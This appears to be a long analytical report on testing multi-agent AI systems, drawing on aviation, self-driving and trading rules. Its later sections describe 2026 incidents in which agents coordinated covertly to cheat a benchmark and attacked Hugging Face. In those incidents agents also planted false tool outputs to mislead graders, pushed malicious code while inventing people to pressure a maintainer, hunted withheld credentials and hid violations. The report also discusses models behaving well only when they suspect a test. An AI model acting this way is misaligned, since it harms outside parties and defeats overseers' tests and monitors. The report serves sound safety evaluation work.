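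A reviewer who reads only flagged episodes won't find the failures that the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI grader for customer transactions that caught about a fifth of the known patterns of failure, and concludes that a flagged rate near zero is almost no evidence of the true rate. If a grader catches 20% of failures, 299 episodes without a flag support an upper limit of 5% on the failure rate, rather than the 1% they would support if the grader caught every failure. Supporting a 1% limit would take 1,497 unflagged episodes. Asking the same model to grade each episode repeatedly hardly helps, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings by one model carried as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ones.

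Comparisons need extra care because a grader may judge one system more accurately than the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using the same error rates to correct both can bias the comparison, especially with a poor grader. A team's record is usually longer than a single agent's and spread over many messages, so the grader may well miss more of the team's failures, which would make the team look safer than it is relative to the baseline. Reid and colleagues advise rechecking the grader against human judgments after any meaningful change to the tasks, models or connections between agents.

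A program can grade an episode if the harm leaves a trace, as in the insurer's price test. In *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,600 test cases, each with a short program that examines the tool calls and the final state of the files, accounts and services. Such a program always gives the same verdict on the same evidence, so a person who finds a mistake can correct every affected episode at once. However, an AI model wrote these programs, so someone still has to check that each one tests for the right harm.

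## Thresholds in aviation, self-driving cars and electronic trading

Regulators in older industries have had to choose between an absolute limit on the failure rate and a limit relative to a baseline. Aviation regulators use both, for different parts of the same airspace. The newest rules for self-driving cars use a careful human driver as the baseline but set no numerical limit. The European rules for electronic trading specify tests instead of a failure rate.

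### Collision avoidance as a multi-agent system

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a device on airliners that tracks nearby aircraft by radio and instructs the pilot to climb or descend when a collision looks likely. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, calls such devices ACAS, and ACAS X is a newer design. When two aircraft carry these devices, the devices exchange messages so that they don't tell both pilots to climb or both to descend. These simple programs and the pilots, who may or may not obey them, form an early multi-agent system.

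The messages are hard to misinterpret. In CAAB's *ANO10 Volume IV* (2024), the Bangladeshi aviation authority's version of the ICAO standard, the field for vertical instructions has two bits, which can mean "no instruction", "do not pass below" or "do not pass above". The fourth combination has no meaning. Extra bits reveal transmission errors. If the two devices choose incompatible manoeuvres, the one on the aircraft with the higher identification number normally changes its choice.

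Carpenter (2004), in *ACAS safety studies*, a review for the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol, explains the usual measure of how well the device works:

Risk ratio = risk of collision with the device ÷ risk of collision without it

In practice, the studies count near-collisions, in which two aircraft pass within about 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A risk ratio of 0.1 means that one near-collision happens with the device for every ten that would have happened without it. The device may have failed to prevent that one, or may have caused it.

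### A million simulated encounters

Real near-collisions are too rare to count, so engineers simulate encounters between two aircraft. The ICAO standard sorts these encounters by altitude (six layers), by how the aircraft climb or descend (19 classes), by how closely they would pass (nine or ten bands) and by which aircraft has the higher number. It requires at least 500 random encounters for each combination, which comes to 1.09 million encounters for the risk ratio.

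The testers then weight the results by how common each kind of encounter is in radar records. Below 10,000 feet, one class makes up 37% of the encounters in the model and another 0.002%, but the testers run at least 500 simulations of each per band. A random sample of a million encounters would contain about 20 of the rare class. The same method would suit the claims office, where testers could simulate as many storm months as quiet ones and weight the results afterwards.

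The standard also fixes every test condition outside the device. The simulated pilot waits five seconds after the first instruction and then accelerates at 0.25 g. These assumptions put every design through the same test, and Carpenter notes that they need not be true. The standard also requires that performance not degrade abruptly when testers vary the assumptions, to exclude designs that work only when they hold.

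Random simulation finds rare failures slowly, even with a million encounters. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) instead uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to search for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. Like red-teaming, this search finds possible failures but does not measure how often they occur.

### The same software over America and Europe

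Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, built their simulation from nine months of US radar data covering 24 million flight hours and 393,077 encounters. They simulated 500,000 encounters. About 3 in 1,000 encounters became near-collisions without TCAS, so plain random sampling would have produced about 1,500 near-collisions without TCAS but only about 24 with it. They therefore sampled dangerous encounters more often and gave each one less weight to compensate.

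The table compares their results for version 7.0 with earlier results from a European traffic model and with the limits ICAO agreed in 1997.

| The other aircraft | ICAO limit (1997) | US traffic | European traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no TCAS | 18% | 12.5% | 23.1% |
| Has TCAS, but the pilot ignores it | 32% | 9.9% | 23.1% |
| Has TCAS, and the pilot obeys it | 4% | 1.6% | 2.0% |

ICAO set its limits by adding a small margin to version 7's results, yet version 7.0 exceeds the 18% limit on European traffic. This doesn't officially count as a failure, because the limits apply only to ICAO's own set of encounters. But it shows that a ratio can depend heavily on the scenarios, even when the chance of a near-collision without TCAS is almost the same, as it was in these two models. Aircraft in the European encounters climbed and descended more, which makes their positions harder for TCAS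 to predict.

TCAS had a better ratio in the United States than in Europe, but the absolute rate of near-collisions was higher there because encounters were seven times as frequent. If no other aircraft had TCAS, an aircraft with version 7.0 would have about 6 near-collisions per million flight hours in the United States and 1.5 in Europe.

Pilots who ignore TCAS instructions make the other aircraft's TCAS less effective. With version 7.0 on US traffic, near-collisions that occurred only because of TCAS amounted to 0.31% of the risk without TCAS when both pilots obeyed, and 4.49% when one did not. A single risk ratio would combine these near-collisions with the ones TCAS failed to prevent. Testers of AI agents could report the failures a safeguard misses separately from those it causes, such as when a checking agent changes a correct figure to a wrong one.

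The ICAO limits also describe the device under good conditions. Carpenter cites a European study that found a risk ratio of 0.03 between two equipped aircraft whose pilots respond as intended. The ratio was 0.30 for European airspace as a whole, which includes unequipped aircraft and pilots who do not respond as intended.

Most of this testing covers only two aircraft at a time. A NASA presentation by Wu on ACAS Xr, a variant of ACAS X, describes about 3.5 million encounters in one set and 7 million in another, all one-on-one. Carpenter reports that six months of radar data yielded only two encounters useful for measuring the risk from third aircraft. Espindle and colleagues replayed encounters over Boston with the surrounding traffic included. They could reproduce only about a quarter of the cases they wanted, but in those cases the change they were testing caused no new alerts with third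 aircraft.

### An absolute limit for the airspace and a ratio for the device

At the end of the 1980s, an ICAO panel drafted both relative and absolute limits on the collisions that the devices might cause or fail to prevent, but it set them all aside in 1993. Carpenter explains that the results depended on how each region manages its traffic, which the designer of a device can't change. The 1997 limits avoid this problem because every design is tested in the same simulated traffic. A ratio also seemed to remove the need to know the collision risk without the device, which was hard to establish. But Carpenter says the most reliable methods for estimating the ratio need that risk as an input and are very sensitive to it.

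ICAO uses an absolute threshold for the airspace itself, the *target level of safety*. The usual figure for planning the distances between aircraft is 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours, applied separately to vertical, sideways and lengthwise spacing. Planners have to meet it without counting on TCAS, which then has to reduce whatever risk remains.

This arrangement would also suit AI safeguards. Suppose the insurer has two offices and adds an audit agent to each to check every payment. In the first office, the other six agents fail in 0.8% of episodes without the auditor and 0.2% with it, so they meet a 1% limit on their own, and the auditor's risk ratio is 0.25. In the second, they fail in 8% of episodes without the auditor and 0.8% with it. The auditor looks better there, with a ratio of 0.1, but the office depends on it to meet the limit, and the failure rate rises tenfold whenever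 the auditor stops working.

When the safeguard is a person who checks every payment, as at Allianz, a company could fairly object that the safeguard is part of the product and that making the agents safe without it is wasteful. The objection is weaker when the safeguard is an auditor that runs on the same model as the agents it checks, since they may all miss the same errors.

A known fault in an aviation system can also stay in service for years. Analysts found in 2000 that TCAS sometimes failed to reverse an instruction when the other aircraft did not follow the instruction it had been given. Espindle and colleagues report that this fault probably contributed to the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany. Version 7.1 corrects the fault. They published their study of the upgrade in 2009, but the ICAO standard did not require the correction on all devices until 2017. Testing was probably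 only one reason for the delay, but a rule that requires thorough testing of every change needs a faster route for repairs, because the old version can keep causing harm until the repair is approved.

A new version must also work with the old ones, since airlines don't all upgrade at the same time. Espindle and colleagues tested encounters between one aircraft using version 7.1 and another using 7.0, and found a risk ratio between those for two aircraft using 7.1 and two using 7.0. ICAO's *Proposal for Amendment ACAS X* reports that the version of ACAS X for airliners would reduce near-collisions by about 20% compared with TCAS 7.1 and would work alongside it. Companies whose agents interact in a shared market would similarly need to test them with each other's older versions.

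### A careful driver as the baseline

The most obvious way to test a self-driving car is to drive it and count the deaths. In *Driving to safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far it would have to go. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

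Showing that a self-driving car is safer than human drivers takes far longer. If its true death rate is 20% lower than theirs, it needs about 5 billion miles of driving for an even chance of showing this. In its announcement, *Autonomous vehicles cannot be test-driven enough miles to demonstrate their safety* (2016), RAND warned that certainty about safety might be impossible before public release. It called for new test methods and for rules that can change with the technology.

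In 2017, a German government commission on the ethics of automated driving proposed licensing these systems only if they cause less harm than human drivers do, which it called a *positive balance of risks*. This is a ratio threshold, in which harm from automated driving divided by harm from ordinary human driving must be below 1. The human baseline includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car could meet the threshold and still make mistakes that an alert driver would not.

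The UN chose a stricter baseline, requiring a driverless car to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Its vehicle-regulation forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls them the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies two texts, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. Canada, for example, still has to put the framework into national law before anyone can enforce it there.

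Manufacturers must test self-driving cars in simulation, on a track and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). They present the results in a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that the car is safe enough. Virtual test tools must meet credibility criteria, and manufacturers must keep monitoring the cars after release, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft approved in January set no single performance metric. According to records on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the drafts relied less on strict pass/fail criteria than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring.

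The UN standard is in effect a ratio threshold of 1, but nobody has counted the crashes of competent and careful drivers as a group, so someone has to construct the baseline. Wimmer distinguishes three approaches: replaying real traffic situations unchanged, altering them, or generating new ones from statistics. A manufacturer that can choose among them has some of the freedom of an AI developer who picks the baseline. The flexible standard lets regulators approve cars without waiting for billions of miles of driving, but two authorities could reasonably reach different verdicts on the same safety case.

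The comparison is also between one car and one driver, so it would not show how much disruption many cars cause together. A city may have thousands of cars running identical software, and if one misreads a road closure, the others may do the same within the hour.

### Trading at twice the recent peak

In electronic trading, programs from many firms react to each other's orders within fractions of a second. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm to have a clear method for developing and testing a trading program before deploying or substantially updating it. A *conformance test* checks that the program communicates correctly with the exchange's system. Testing takes place in an environment separate from live trading. The firm then deploys the program under preset limits, such as how many orders it may send and how much money it may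 commit.

The firm must also stress-test its systems once a year. In one test, the systems must handle twice the highest number of messages that the firm sent and received during the previous six months.

This ratio threshold applies to the difficulty of the test rather than to the harm. It avoids the usual statistical trouble with ratios because a firm can count its messages exactly. The regulation probably uses a multiple because a fixed number would be trivial for a large bank and unreachable for a small firm. Its weakness is that the requirement falls after six quiet months, even if the next crisis brings far more than twice the traffic of those months.

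*General Organisational Requirements*, a chapter of the UK text of the regulation, also requires further testing after substantial changes to the trading system or to its access to an exchange. For every material change to the software, the firm must record when it happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it. The UK kept the regulation after leaving the EU, and the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook lists the testing chapter as last updated in October 2025, so firms that trade in both places have to check both texts.

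### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how the loss happened.

Knight was installing new code on eight servers that sent orders to exchanges, and a technician missed one. That server still held an old routine that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once activated it. The routine was supposed to stop when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the step that counted completed shares and never retested the routine. When 212 customer orders arrived, the missed server kept sending new orders, which led to 4 million trades. Another part of Knight's software had registered that the customers'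 orders were complete, but that information never reached the server.

Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails about the error, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated the old routine there too and made the losses worse.

The faulty server didn't have the new code, so testing that code more thoroughly would not have found the fault. A test of all eight servers as installed could have found it. According to the SEC, a second technician comparing the servers could have found it too. Knight introduced the code in stages that limited the number of servers but not the amount of money at risk. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but no software enforced it.

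A US rule already required brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to prevent such errors. Knight's compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order-sending program itself malfunctioned. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday. The company had responded with fixes for that particular problem. European-style limits on a new program's orders would probably have reduced the loss in August if software had enforced them.

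### What carries over to agents built on language models

Aviation's encounter models depend on measured traffic, and the insurer has only part of the equivalent data. Its years of real claims let it simulate storms and customers in realistic proportions, but it has no record of the messages that six new agents will send each other. Rewording an instruction may change all of those messages. The first good data will come from a pilot deployment, and it may be out of date after the next change to the agents' underlying model.

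TCAS also behaves far more predictably than a language model, so Espindle and colleagues could run the same encounter with both versions and attribute any difference to the upgrade. In encounters with aircraft without TCAS, upgrading from version 7.0 to 7.1 would prevent 105 near-collisions per billion flight hours and lead to 1.6 that version 7.0 would have prevented. With language models, a single pair of runs is weak evidence, and repeating every scenario is expensive. At Bhardwaj's estimate of 5 to 15 dollars a run, even one pass through 1.09 million episodes would cost between 5 and 16 million dollars.

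To address stability, the UN's driving rules prohibit reliance on systems that modify themselves and learn in real time. A similar rule for AI agents would need to specify whether memory counts as learning. In the AI Village, the agents' models stayed the same while a polite refusal became an endorsement in their notes, so a rule that prohibited only changes to the models would not have covered that change.

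Developers can make agents easier to test by limiting their messages to a small vocabulary, as TCAS does. The insurer could let the approval agent send the payment agent only a claim number, an amount and the word "pay" or "hold". Software could reject anything else, and testers could try every kind of message. Barrak's experiments suggest that fixed formats can also improve accuracy.

The trading rules are the easiest to transfer, because nobody has to predict a system's behaviour to limit what it may do. Ordinary software could block any repair payment more than 15% above an independent quote from before the storm, which would stop the drifting roof price on day five. Doubling the message load would also be an easy test to run on a team of agents. Testers should count the messages the agents send in response, because in Anthropic's experiment the agents created the overload themselves by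 requesting a slot 30 times a second.

Knight's attempt to undo its update suggests also testing a return to the previous version. If the insurer goes back to last month's valuation agent, that agent will work with a price table and claim files that newer agents have written, and that combination may be untested.

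## Incident reports: what testing missed

Knight Capital's faulty server did its damage in live trading, but the best-documented AI agent incidents of 2026 happened during tests. Agents meant to attack practice targets reached real companies, so each test itself put outsiders at risk. Earlier testing had missed this behaviour.

### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to attack a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and sandbox, without the filters that normally block hacking. It meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

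Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, working for METR and for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing these events (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). All the agents could download software from one internal store, and some, usually those whose task was impossible, began to leave each other notes in it. OpenAI reports that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Those tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The longer OpenAI let a model reason, the more likely it was to join in.

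Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the investigation that within four hours the agents had found a general way to produce the required answers. OpenAI's grader would apparently have accepted these answers, because it did not check how agents had found them. But the agents had read the benchmark's paper and expected the grader to check. They spent much of the next three days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. One agent organised a large part of the effort. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task but give the rest useful information. Wijk and colleagues think that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have got as far, even if it had run for a long time.

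OpenAI had several warnings. Agents had left notes in the same store during training in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity late that month. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were using an improvised message board, and on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The store broke down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

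Testing one agent on an impossible task could have revealed a tendency to cheat, and Anderson suspects that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. But a single-agent test would not have shown agents pooling their discoveries. A system-level test with a few dozen agents, a shared store and some impossible tasks probably would have, since more than 50 agents joined the board within hours. Four hours would have been long enough to see the board and the cheating, but the agents first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers about three days after the board appeared. The store also belonged on any list of channels to test because one agent could write to it and another could read it, as with the insurer's price table.

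The incident also shows how a pass criterion can go wrong. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. This counts as one failed episode, not hundreds of independent failures. In one training run for the model that led the attack, serious unauthorised communication between agents, such as sharing data, rose sharply while the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, so a limit on the overall rate would have given no warning of the increase.

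Graders can also be misled if agents can alter the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had planted false tool outputs in at least 96 of about 1,300 records. All the cases they found were small and obvious trials. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may refer to different logs. Either way, a test of agents this capable needs a record that the agents cannot write to.

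### What earlier runs left on the internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to plant harmful code in a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

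AISI was testing one agent per run, but one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The runs therefore did not begin from a fixed starting state, because what earlier runs had put on the internet was still there. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) contained an unsanctioned action. This is a poor estimate of a failure rate because the runs influenced each other and one agent took most of the unsanctioned actions in a sustained effort.

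Mythos 5 had done fairly well in pre-release tests. Anthropic's system card rated its behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and better than that of every earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview, although it mentioned occasional reckless actions. To catch the collaboration, testers would have needed a simulated internet that kept its contents between runs and included public websites among the channels. The actions spanned about three days, so short episodes that each started in a fresh environment would probably have missed it.

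Impossible tasks also contributed to the misbehavior here. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI had seen a similar case, in which a model with an accidentally impossible task ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. But some agents in the July runs misbehaved even though they had everything they needed for the intended solution, so checking that every task is solvable would reduce such misbehavior but not eliminate it.

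### Four incidents with one agent each

Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which its models might have had internet access, and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. A fourth incident, from January, was in transcripts that the search had missed. In its later assessment of all four, Anthropic (2026) describes a wider search of 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found no other case as severe.

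All four incidents occurred in exercises from the same outside partner. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts and stopped when it recognised that they were real. When Anthropic reran it from earlier points, however, it usually carried on. An early version of Opus 4.6 also attacked real systems, after failing to abort its task.

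Each of the seven runs involved a single Claude agent, so a system-level test would have added little. The gap in testing was that Anthropic had never given its models a hacking exercise that sent mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. The length of the runs, 10 to 34 hours, may also have mattered.

Anthropic has since built that scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models' rates are about 0.4 times that of Mythos 5, so they would easily meet a relative limit of 1.1 but exceed any plausible absolute limit. Anthropic finds it hard to say how worrying the 30% is, because the scenario really was a simulation and the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that it was.

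One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the same reasoning that nothing was real. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. The first monitor's miss supports the earlier advice to grade the bank ledger instead of the agents' account of it.

### Containing the test

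A rule that applies only to released products would not have covered any of these incidents. It could make them more likely, because long tests with many agents and few safeguards are more dangerous to run than short tests of a single agent. A rule that requires such tests must also require testers to contain them.

| Incident | Why agents could reach real systems | How the tester found out | Time until then |
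|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | They exploited a shared internal service | Alert about unusual activity | 8 days after the first command on Hugging Face's servers |
| AISI's hacking test | Testers had allowed internet access | Alert about outgoing data | About 3 days after the behaviour began |
| Anthropic's January incident | A mistake left internet access open | Search of old transcripts | About 7 months |

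In the first case, the victim, Hugging Face, noticed the incident before the tester, OpenAI, did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's own AI-assisted monitoring with the detection and describes a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI linked the incident to its own testing four days after Hugging Face went public.

The testers' changes since then would be a reasonable start for a containment rule. OpenAI now requires high-risk agents to run in stronger sandboxes behind two independent layers of network isolation, so an agent that breaks through one layer is still contained by the other. AISI requires testers to justify internet access and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a run. Both incidents with communicating agents also suggest that testers should clear shared stores and outside accounts between episodes.

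Someone must also be required to stop the test when an alert warrants it. According to OpenAI, its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but an alert in June had already led staff to the message board, and they let the run continue. OpenAI's new procedure addresses this more directly, because staff who respond to a severe alert are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

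These measures have limits. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers do not expect better security alone to solve this. Isolation can also make a test less informative. AISI had allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it. Cutting the insurer's claims agents off from the internet would make its tests only slightly less realistic, since the agents can work with a simulated bank and customers.

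### Twenty-four hours before internal use

In February 2026 Anthropic tried requiring a short test before using a model inside the company. It kept an early version of Claude Mythos Preview out of its coding tools for 24 hours while a team from several departments examined the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes about a dozen lines of testing that ran in parallel. In one, another AI model played the user in many invented situations, and in another, the team replayed a week of real coding requests from staff. Security specialists also tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that define it, but it refused. The team found no evidence of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead.

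Staff then used the model widely, and Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents. An early version published internal technical material that a colleague had wanted kept private. Another was asked to end one evaluation on a server and ended everyone's similar evaluations. Early versions also searched for passwords and other credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, and in rare cases they hid what they had done. According to the system card, the 24-hour test missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only in monitored internal use.

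It gives several reasons why testing missed problems. The automated user could not convincingly imitate very long working sessions, and many of the worst behaviours were rare. A small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of work the whole company would bring. The deadline also led testers to focus on the most blatant failures. The 24-hour limit applied to the whole exercise, so it doesn't show whether 24-hour episodes are long enough.

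Rarity alone might explain much of what testing missed. Attempts to conceal a violation occurred in less than 0.001% of interactions. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 interactions for a 95% chance of seeing one. A small group cannot produce that many by hand in a day, and automated testing would help only if it reproduced the conditions in which the model misbehaves.

A ratio threshold would not have helped, because every version of Mythos Preview seemed safer than Opus 4.6 on the tests that isolated its behavioural tendencies. Anthropic attributes the greater risk to the model's abilities and to the harder, less closely supervised work that staff gave it. Failures became less frequent, but each could do more damage. A ratio of failure rates doesn't measure that damage or how much the model is used.

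Anthropic still considers the test worthwhile and plans to repeat it, with rehearsals on earlier versions and more testing inside the tools that staff actually use. None of the types of testing named in the system card involved several agents together.

### When a model suspects a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's suspicion that it is being tested. The suspicion may appear in the model's written reasoning or only in its internal activity, which researchers can partly decode. By decoding this activity, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. Anthropic later reported that Sonnet 5 stated this suspicion significantly more often than earlier models did.

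Mythos 5.2 voices suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Help Net Security does not give the rate, and it can't be estimated from the 29% figure for Mythos Preview, which comes from decoding that model's internal activity rather than from what it wrote.

The danger is that a model may behave well only when it suspects a test. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in testing and act differently after release. In the worst case, suspicion always prevents failure, and then

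Measured failure rate = (1 − s) × f

where s is the share of episodes in which the model suspects a test and f is the failure rate in the others. Suppose, for example, that s is 96% and f is 10%. The measured rate is then 0.4%. The system meets a limit of 1% and then fails in 10% of episodes once it is at work and suspects nothing.

Clean episodes also lose most of their value as evidence. Of the 299 that would normally support a 1% limit, only about 12 would be free of suspicion, and 12 clean episodes support a limit of 22%. If suspicion appeared in 29% of episodes, about 212 would remain, which would support a limit of 1.4%.

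Testers cannot correct their results by multiplying them by a fixed factor, because a model's suspicion that it is being tested sometimes raises the measured rate of misbehavior instead of lowering it. The newer models in Anthropic's reconstructed hacking exercise attacked only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might have been more careful if they had believed the targets were real, in which case the measured 30% is too high. The ratio between two models' rates is also unreliable when one model is more suspicious than the other. Nobody can tell how much of the drop in sandbox violations, from 39% with Mythos 5 to 3.1% with Mythos 5.2, would also occur outside a test.

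One agent that suspects a test may be enough to alert the others. If each of the insurer's six agents independently suspected a test in 29% of episodes, at least one would do so in 87% of episodes.

One remedy is to suppress the internal activity associated with a model's suspicion that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic included a version of this in its 24-hour test. The method requires access to the model's internals, which Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have. A company that rents its models, as the insurer presumably would, can at least build test scenarios from real claims and test the models with the same instructions it will use in deployment.

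### Few cases and interested witnesses

All the 2026 incidents described here, apart from those in Anthropic's internal use, come from hacking tests with some safeguards switched off. The insurer cannot use them to estimate how often six claims agents will overpay. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that adding the software and instructions of its commercial products could reduce its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. If further testing confirms this, the July tests greatly exaggerated the risk to ordinary customers, though they showed what could happen if those safeguards failed.

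Nobody publishes a count of multi-agent systems that ran without trouble, so the incident reports can't be used to calculate how often these systems fail. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts comes closest to providing such a count. But it looked first for signs of internet access, so it would have missed a group of agents that slowly inflated repair prices in a closed office. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

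The companies and institutes that ran the tests also supplied most of the evidence. OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate, excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from the investigation, and could redact non-public information. The investigators took no payment and state that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that they considered whether their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. To analyze more than a thousand very long records, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and found that its analysis contained mistakes and often reflected the viewpoint of the agents it was studying.

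A developer's first account of an incident can also change. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had written that it believed it was in a simulation. After more analysis, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way. It has published the full Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to an investigation by METR. It also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures.

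### Large groups or monitored pilots

The incidents led experts to call on developers to test agents in large groups instead of one by one, under controls like those of the nuclear industry, according to a Politico article that the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reported on in September 2026. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said his greatest worry about the Hugging Face incident was that a thousand communicating agents had produced behaviour that no single agent could have. Anderson argues that tests of one agent might bring out the same bad behaviour but cannot show how a group will develop or what it will be able to do.

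The main evidence for putting the effort into pilots and monitoring instead is Mythos Preview, whose worst behaviour appeared only when many people gave it real work. A planned group test might also have missed the message board. The test's designers would probably have given the agents an official way to communicate and tasks they could solve, so the agents would have had little reason to improvise. Imogen Stead of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, argued in the same coverage for much better continuous monitoring, with data available to governments and labs in real time.

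Pilots can also miss problems. Anthropic shared early versions of Mythos Preview with a few outside partners, who reported no serious incidents, but Anthropic's own much heavier use produced dozens. Pilots also run on real systems, so some of the harm has already happened by the time monitoring detects it.

Multi-agent testing and monitored use seem to suit different failures. A test with fifty agents, a shared store and a few impossible tasks could have revealed the message board in an afternoon, at no risk to Hugging Face if the containment held. Such a test is poorly suited to finding concealment that occurs once in 100,000 interactions, however many agents take part, and monitored use is likely to find more of it.
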